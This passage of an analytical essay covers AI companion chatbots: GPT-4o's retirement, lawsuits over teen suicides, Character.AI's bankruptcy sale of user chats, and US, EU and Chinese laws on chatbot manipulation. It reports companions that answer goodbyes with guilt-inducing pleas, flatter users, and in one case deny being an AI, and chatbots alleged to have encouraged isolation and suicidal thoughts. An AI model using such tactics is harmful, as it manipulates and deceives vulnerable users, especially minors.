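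OpenAI had some reason to think it was protecting users. It had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and it listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. A member of its technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that they hoped it would die soon. But if OpenAI had thought the model dangerous, it probably wouldn't have sold it to its most attached users for another six months. Switching models during emotional conversations is better evidence that OpenAI meant to protect users, because it annoyed paying customers and brought in no obvious revenue. The retirement looks more like a routine decision to stop running an old model for a small group of users.

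Users' protests don't show whether they were better off with GPT-4o, just as Ana's approval wouldn't show that her companion had been good for her. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety concern. But people might also oppose the removal of a model that did them good. Users had little say in the retirement anyway, because OpenAI had already decided on it when it gave them two weeks' notice.

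The campaign was still going on 7 October 2026, when one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it themselves. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). If OpenAI published the weights, no operator could take GPT-4o away from its users again, but OpenAI also couldn't repair or restrain a model that families have accused of contributing to deaths.

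### Lawsuits over deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. His mother sued Character.AI that October, alleging that he had been drawn into a sexual and romantic relationship with one of its characters and that the company had released a product dangerous for children. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true, so the ruling didn't establish what had caused his death.

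Other families also sued, and early in 2026 Character.AI settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, as Dupré reports. A settlement neither proves nor refutes such accusations. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more and make painful conversations public. In January 2026 the Kentucky Attorney General filed a separate complaint, alleging that the service encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation and exposes minors to sexual content.

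The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had become his closest confidant, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In November 2025, families and users filed seven more lawsuits in California, four over suicides, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

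On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. This is a narrower admission than saying that the safeguards failed in their son's case or that their failure killed him. But it matters a great deal for companion chatbots, which are designed for long conversations. It also weakens the argument based on the 100 referrals, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline many times and still say something terrible in between.

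### What one case can establish

A transcript can prove that a chatbot gave a user a particular reply. If the operator has claimed that its safeguards prevent such replies, one transcript is enough to disprove the claim, and the operator should fix the fault without waiting to learn how common it is.

Showing that the reply caused a death is much harder. As with Claude's most attached users, growing attachment may be a symptom of a crisis as well as a cause. Lawyers choose which families to represent and which messages to quote, and the user, who could best have said what the conversations meant to him, is dead. The Replika removal is easier to interpret because it reached everyone on a known date, and researchers could compare thousands of posts from before and after.

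Lawsuits also can't show whether a chatbot causes more deaths than it prevents, however many are filed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people use a chatbot, and that 1,000 of them would die by suicide in a year if it didn't exist. If it contributes to 50 deaths and prevents 80, then 970 users die. If those numbers are reversed, 1,030 die. The lawsuits would look much the same in both cases, because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits. De Freitas and colleagues cite some evidence of a benefit, a study in which Replika users reported fewer suicidal thoughts. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use the chatbot.

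This uncertainty doesn't excuse the operator. A hospital that saves many patients is still responsible for one it harms through carelessness. Similarly, a chatbot that prevented 80 deaths and contributed to 50 others could probably have prevented the 80 without contributing to the 50.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI announced in late October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chat (Fortune, 2025). It phased in the ban over about four weeks, first limiting minors to two hours of chat a day and then reducing the limit. Minors could still use its characters to make things such as stories and videos. According to Giella, the company called these measures "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors' measures.

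The ban came a year after the first lawsuit over a death, while parents and lawmakers were pressing the company about child safety. It protected the company from further claims, but it probably also protected some teenagers. Mixed motives don't make it a worse decision. Paternalism also needs less justification when the person is 14. Even a soft paternalist can doubt that a child understands the risks of a companion that is always available and never tires of him.

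But some teenagers presumably grieved for their characters after the ban, as adults had for their Replikas, and a lonely 15-year-old may have lost his only confidant. The gradual reduction gave teenagers time to say goodbye, which Luka hadn't given its users. The most important question about the ban is whether these teenagers then found a person to talk to or moved to a less careful app, and the company was in a good position to ask them.

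### Who inherits the companions

A year after the ban, Character.AI was bankrupt. It told users in *An Update on Character.ai* that it had faced "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In court, it blamed high development costs and reported more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Both explanations may be right, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

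The company assured users in October that its privacy policy still protected their information. By 16 November it had a contract to sell the platform to Smirks and Pangs for $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the deal needed a court order to transfer users' chats without asking for their consent again, and that the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

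Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the plan to auction users' chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) points out that Character.AI had told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The proposed terms would have let the buyer keep a user's data after she asked for its deletion, and pass it on to someone else. The files include risk scores the company gave to users it flagged, and conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, some with characters posing as therapists.

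The judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The price rose to more than $32 million after the auction. The final terms exclude minors' accounts, as the attorneys general had asked, but that can't help children who gave a false age unless the company has identified them as minors. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers what a 19-year-old told a character when she was 15.

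Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* describes Smirks and Pangs as a new owner that will keep the platform running and is committed to its safety and privacy standards. This is a fair point, because if the chat histories stayed behind, users would log in to find characters with no memory of them, which for some would be as bad as a closure. But the new owner could also use the files that let a companion remember users to learn what they have confided, and their reasons for trusting the old owner may not apply to the new one. A stated commitment to standards isn't a contract with users, although the judge could still attach conditions before approving the sale.

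The new owner may also be under pressure to earn more from users. If the platform kept losing $8 million a month, four months of losses would equal the purchase price. Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims, and has said it will hire most of the staff. The new owner may therefore get the companions without most of the people who know how their safeguards work.

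The company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer in such a sale generally takes over the business without its old debts and legal liabilities. A family with a claim over something a character said in 2025 would then usually have to seek compensation from what is left of the bankrupt company, while the new owner kept running the character for other users.

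Users could object to the sale, but the notice required objections in writing, under the bankruptcy rules, by 18 November, two days after Smirks and Pangs signed its contract. They could raise narrower objections, such as to the choice of winning bidder, at the hearing. A user who doesn't want the new owner to have her chats can download them and delete her account before the sale closes, which the company expects around 31 December, but she would then lose her companion. The announced terms don't let her keep the companion while withholding her old chats from its new owner.

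## What operators promise and what the law requires

Character.AI's privacy promises will end when its sale closes, and an operator that stays in business can often drop a promise by editing a web page. A promise about influence protects users only if outsiders can check whether the operator keeps it, or if someone can enforce it.

### Replika and human flourishing

Kuyda, Replika's founder, thinks companions could do enormous harm if companies build them to hold people's attention. In a TED talk, she proposed designing companions for human flourishing instead of time in the app. She also argues against funding them with advertising, which rewards a company for every extra minute people spend there.

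Users can see for themselves whether Replika shows advertisements. It showed none at the time of the farewell audit, but its companions answered 31% of goodbyes with a manipulative reply.

Flourishing is much harder to check, because Kuyda could mean several things by it. When she defended charging for intimate chat by saying it might help people feel better, she was using a hedonist's standard. Manzini and colleagues mean personal growth, and a companion could easily make users feel better without helping them grow. Replika would have to say which it measures and publish results for users over a year or more, including those who left. The nearest independent evidence is the three-week Replika trial, which was too small to settle the question.

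### OpenAI's measures of success

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. But it also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

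Return visits are a reasonable measure for someone who wants help with her lab results but a poor one for someone lonely, because a chatbot whose comfort wears off by the next afternoon would bring her back every day. OpenAI has therefore played down one measure of engagement and kept another. Outsiders can't see which figures its managers try to raise. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which gives it more reason to want long sessions than it had when it made this promise.

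OpenAI's promise about users' ties to other people is easier to check. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, to say explicitly that the models should support and respect users' real-world relationships. Anyone can tell ChatGPT that they prefer it to people and see how it responds.

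OpenAI also published results for emotional reliance, which in its tests means signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It measured how often replies from an updated GPT-5, released in October 2025, broke the company's guidelines.

| Who judged the replies | Compared with | Fall in bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| An AI, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 in August 2025 | 95% |
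| OpenAI's own estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 in August 2025 | About 80% |
| Clinicians, on 507 difficult cases | GPT-4o | 42% |

The first figure comes from scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, where the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6%, so unacceptable ones fell from 49.3% to 2.4%. The clinicians found the smallest improvement, which may be partly because they compared the new model with a different old one. But they were the only human judges whose results OpenAI reported separately.

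OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad replies and used them first to train the model, then to track its progress. A high score therefore shows mainly that the model learned to reply as OpenAI wanted, and is weaker evidence that those replies are right. Across OpenAI's three mental health topics, pairs of clinicians agreed on 71–77% of replies, compared with the 50% expected if each had picked one of two ratings at random.

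The results are still much more useful than a claim without numbers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* credited GPT-5 with meaningful improvements in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. On the test OpenAI published that October, the August version of the model failed about half the time. Both statements can be true because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, but readers of the earlier statement would not have guessed the failure rate. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release testing.

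OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users it reported in spring 2025. Its published figures don't show whether those people saw more of their friends after ChatGPT suggested it. The tests measure what the model says, and only a trial that follows users could show whether their behavior changes.

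### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not because we feel compelled to. It also says Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while helping them find other sources of support.

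The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, but a year with a chatbot may change what she endorses. Another passage offers a better test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. A plea that depends on hiding its purpose fails both this test and Baier's.

Some of these promises also cover companies that build their own products on Claude. These companies may give Claude a name and a personality, but they may not have it manipulate users against the users' own interests, for example by exploiting their emotions. An outsider could test whether this rule holds by running the farewell audit on a companion that uses Claude. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much weight the constitution has in training compared with users' ratings.

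The most relevant published result is Anthropic's own study, *Who's in Charge?* The conversations it analyzed took place in December 2025, a month before the constitution came out, so they provide a baseline for judging the constitution but don't test it.

### Laws that require a notice

Users can't enforce any of these documents directly, but legislators have begun to impose legal duties on operators. By July 2026, 12 American states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

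New York's companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The other main duty, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, is to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that breaks the law, and WSHU (2025) reports that the fines will help fund suicide prevention.

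California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, gives adults less notice. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. Ana downloaded an app that describes itself as an AI, so its operator may owe her no notice. Operators must notify users they know are minors and remind them every three hours to take a break. They must also have and publish a crisis protocol for all users.

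SB 243 is stronger than New York's law in one respect, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media and supports tougher rules, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has similarly required that people be told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An operator could satisfy all three laws and still have its companion tell Ana every night that it gets lonely when she leaves.

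### Whether reminders help

The case for a notice is strongest for people who might not realize the companion is an AI. The experimental companion Day told a participant that it wasn't an AI, and a child or someone in the middle of a delusion might have believed it. A notice from the operator's software also reaches the user no matter what character the companion is playing.

But the three-hour rule will seldom apply. Even by the higher estimate, Character.AI's users average two hours a day, so a typical New York user would see the notice only once, at the start.

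The notice also discloses something most users already know. That knowledge didn't protect people from flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, and it didn't stop one woman from feeling guilty about replacing her companion's pleas.

Reminding users that a companion isn't human may be unkind to some of them. People often confide in a companion because it isn't human and won't judge them, so they learn nothing from the notice. Someone with nobody else to talk to may take it as a reminder that they are alone. In the middle of a painful conversation, an official notice could hurt as much as an affectionate companion suddenly advising the user to meet real people.

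Reminders to take a break are more promising, because Ana can lose track of time even if she understands what she is talking to. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown a pop-up that asks whether this is a good time for a break, with the buttons "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on whether the reminders shorten sessions. On a companion app, the character could also undo the reminder's effect by answering the user's goodbye with "You're leaving already?" Neither New York's 2025 law nor SB 243 forbids this.

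A notice about the operator's purpose might do more, because De Freitas found that people who suspect manipulation are harder to draw in. Ana could read "This companion may try to keep you talking when you say goodbye" instead of "This is an AI". An operator willing to write that would probably rather remove the pleas, so a law requiring this notice might work mainly by embarrassing operators. Operators could compare the three kinds of notice in a few weeks by showing each to a random group of users and measuring session length, mood and how many returned to the app the next day.

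### Rules on influence itself

Four sets of rules go further and limit what a chatbot may do to its user.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban protects adults, and it applies whether the distortion is the operator's aim or only the effect. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

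The goodnight plea is manipulative and changes what Ana does, but half an hour of lost sleep probably doesn't count as significant harm under the act. The act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, at least where a system exploits someone's vulnerabilities, so a year of such nights might qualify. Somebody would then have to show that the pleas caused the harm, which is difficult for the same reasons as in the lawsuits over deaths.

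China has rules specifically for human-like AI. Five government bodies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks that prompted the rules. The regulator's draft of December 2025 prohibited operators from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also prohibited "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and required operators of emotional companions to let users leave without obstruction.

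That last provision would rule out the goodnight plea without requiring proof of harm or intent. But the draft covered only services offered to the public in mainland China, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains. It would not have protected American users of Talkie, a Chinese company's app that did badly in the farewell audit.

The two newest American laws protect only people under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 in September 2026. The act (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, simulating romance, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or giving praise out of proportion to the context. The companion must not ask for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended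 on them. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child gets no push notifications and can use the companion for at most one hour per session and two hours a day. Most of these rules take effect on 1 July 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 kinds of feature that operators may not provide to minors. The banned features include flattery, emotional appeals, personal opinions, claims to be alive or to have a relationship with the user, and unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The act covers any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, so it applies to general-purpose assistants as well as companions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

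| Law | Who is protected | Notices and reminders | Crisis steps | Limits on emotional tactics | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | All users | "Not a human" at the start and every three hours | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help | None | Attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with more for known minors | AI notice if people could be misled; break reminders for minors | Refer the user to help | None | Anyone a violation injures |
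| California's SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Under-18s | Regular AI notices, usage reminders and time limits | Refer the child to help; alert a parent or connect the child to a helpline | Flattery, romance, claimed feelings, discouraging breaks | Public prosecutors, and injured children or their parents |
| New York's S9051B, from January 2027 | Under-18s | None beyond the 2025 law | Bans promoting suicide or self-harm | Flattery, emotional appeals, claimed relationships, old personal details | Attorney general |
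| EU AI Act | Everyone | AI notice unless obvious | None specific to chatbots | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Mainly national authorities |
| China's rules, as drafted in December 2025 | Everyone, with more for minors and older people | AI notice, and a break reminder after two hours | A person takes over the conversation | Emotional traps, designing for dependence, obstructing exit | Government regulators |

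If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, SB 1119 lets the operator either alert the child's parents or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. The press sometimes made the act sound stricter than it is. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents.

SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and sets no delayed date for doing so, so those duties should end on 1 January 2027. Most of the replacements start six months later. In those six months, unless another law applies, California will not require operators to remind children to take a break.

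### If Ana were sixteen

Because Ana is an adult, the new state laws in New York and California leave an operator free to use everything in the bravery, sister and goodnight cases on her, as long as it gives her any notice it owes. The result would be very different if she were 16.

| Message | New York, from January 2027 | California, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| "You are braver than you think", citing the cold meal | Unlawful, because it uses something personal from an earlier session | Lawful if the praise fits the facts and the companion may use its memory |
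| "I would be proud of you" | Unlawful | The operator must try to prevent it |
| "It gets lonely when you go" | Unlawful | The operator must try to prevent it |
| "You told me in March that you miss her" | Unlawful, for the same reason as the first | Lawful if the companion may use its memory |

Both laws prohibit the message about pride and the goodnight plea, which are also the two most manipulative messages according to the philosophical accounts. They differ on the honest reminder. New York bans the use of anything personal that a minor said more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This stops an operator from exploiting an old confession, but it also stops a companion from helping a teenager keep to a goal she set herself. California requires long-term memory to be off by default but lets a parent turn it on. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may also turn it on by default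 if effective safeguards are in place.

New York's list would cover even a reply that OpenAI presents as good behaviour. In OpenAI's example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is "really glad" they enjoy talking with it, then encourages them to spend time with others. Critics of companions want that encouragement, but "really glad" suggests that the chatbot has human emotions. A small change of wording would fix this reply, but it is harder to remove every sentence that sounds like an opinion or a feeling from millions of conversations.

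Justine Gluck, an analyst at the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, and that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California's wording is easier to comply with because it forbids flattery only when it is excessive and requires only reasonable measures.

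### Audits, fines and investigations

Enforcing a ban on emotional tactics requires someone to look for them. SB 1119 provides for independent audits by 2029 and every two years after that, and gives the auditors access to whatever documents they reasonably need. With that access, auditors could answer questions that outsiders can't, such as whether a chatbot's plea came from an instruction or from training. The attorney general will get a summary of each audit and can request the full report for cause, while the public will see only a high-level summary.

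However, until 2032 the audits apply only to operators with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, which excludes most companies that sell companionship. Character.AI, the best known of them, took in roughly $64 million a year at its August 2026 rate. The audits will cover giant companies whose chatbots some people use for company, such as OpenAI, which supported the act.

Regulators have also used older laws. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's operator, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had not adequately explained that use, and had no age checks when the authority intervened in February 2023. The authority did not penalize Luka for how Replika's companions treated the adults who were attached to them.

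In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's operator, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. Luka wasn't one of the seven. The FTC can use such an inquiry to obtain the internal records that would show whether a company keeps its promises, without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

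American law also forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a promise can become enforceable once a company publishes it. If an operator said it didn't try to maximise the time users spend in its app but paid its managers bonuses for longer sessions, the FTC could act against it. The FTC could do much less about a promise to help people flourish, because nobody could prove it false. Specific promises are more useful to users and riskier for operators, which may be why companies make so few of them. States have similar laws, and eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

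### Who loses from a ban

Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, in 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but said he wanted an approach that didn't effectively ban young people from using the technology. New York's Business Council, which represents employers, made the same objection to an earlier version of S9051B, warning in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill would shut minors out of educational and general-purpose tools.

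The penalties in S9051B could lead operators to bar minors from using chatbots, which the bill itself doesn't do. Suppose 10,000 minors in New York each get 20 replies a day from a chatbot, and one reply in 1,000 contains something that counts as flattery. That makes 200 violations a day. If a court treated each as separate and imposed the maximum of $25,000, the operator would owe $5 million for one day. A court would probably be more lenient, but an operator that earned little from teenagers might still bar them to avoid the risk.

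Some of the teenagers who lost access would have been benefiting, like the Reddit users who tried out pronouns or practised romantic conversation with a chatbot. *SB 1119* (2026), from California's Assembly Committee on Judiciary, acknowledges that companions can offer support and comfort. Banning particular tactics keeps most of these benefits, because people can practise conversation with a companion that doesn't beg them to stay. Banning memory, opinions and questions about feelings removes many more of the benefits.

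The objection is stronger for adults. A woman who asks for a jealous boyfriend in a story knows what she is getting, and a law that stopped her would be paternalistic about her goals. This justifies letting adults opt in to such characters, but it doesn't justify letting operators use guilt on everyone. A rule that companions must accept a goodbye unless the user has asked for something else would protect Ana without taking anything from her.

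### The price of checking ages

Laws that protect only minors require operators to find out who is a minor, which means checking adults too. Under S9051B, an operator may provide the features banned for minors only to users whose age it has checked and whom it doesn't know to be minors. It can't rely on a user's word alone. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either doesn't depend on government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires the operator to keep it.

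Age checks reduce privacy more on a companion app than on most websites, because they can attach a name or a face to someone's confessions. Users who keep their companions secret may quit an app that helps them rather than send it a photograph. The danger is smaller if the operator actually deletes the data. Character.AI's users have just seen how little control they have over their files when a company fails.

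If an age check misclassified 5% of the minors and 5% of the adults among Character.AI's 21 million American accounts, it would treat 105,000 minors as adults and 945,000 adults as minors. Those adults would then have to prove their age by a more intrusive method or accept a companion made for teenagers.

California offers two less intrusive options. An operator can use an age bracket supplied by the user's phone or app store, so it doesn't need to see any documents, or it can skip the check and give every user most of the protections meant for children. The second option doesn't reduce users' privacy, but the time limits would apply to adults as well as the ban on flattery, and few operators that depend on long conversations will choose it. If lawmakers instead applied the rules against guilt-tripping users, falsely claiming feelings and obstructing goodbyes to users of every age, nobody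 would have to prove their age to get that protection. Operators would need age checks only for rules that depend on age, such as those on sexual content, parental controls and hours of use.
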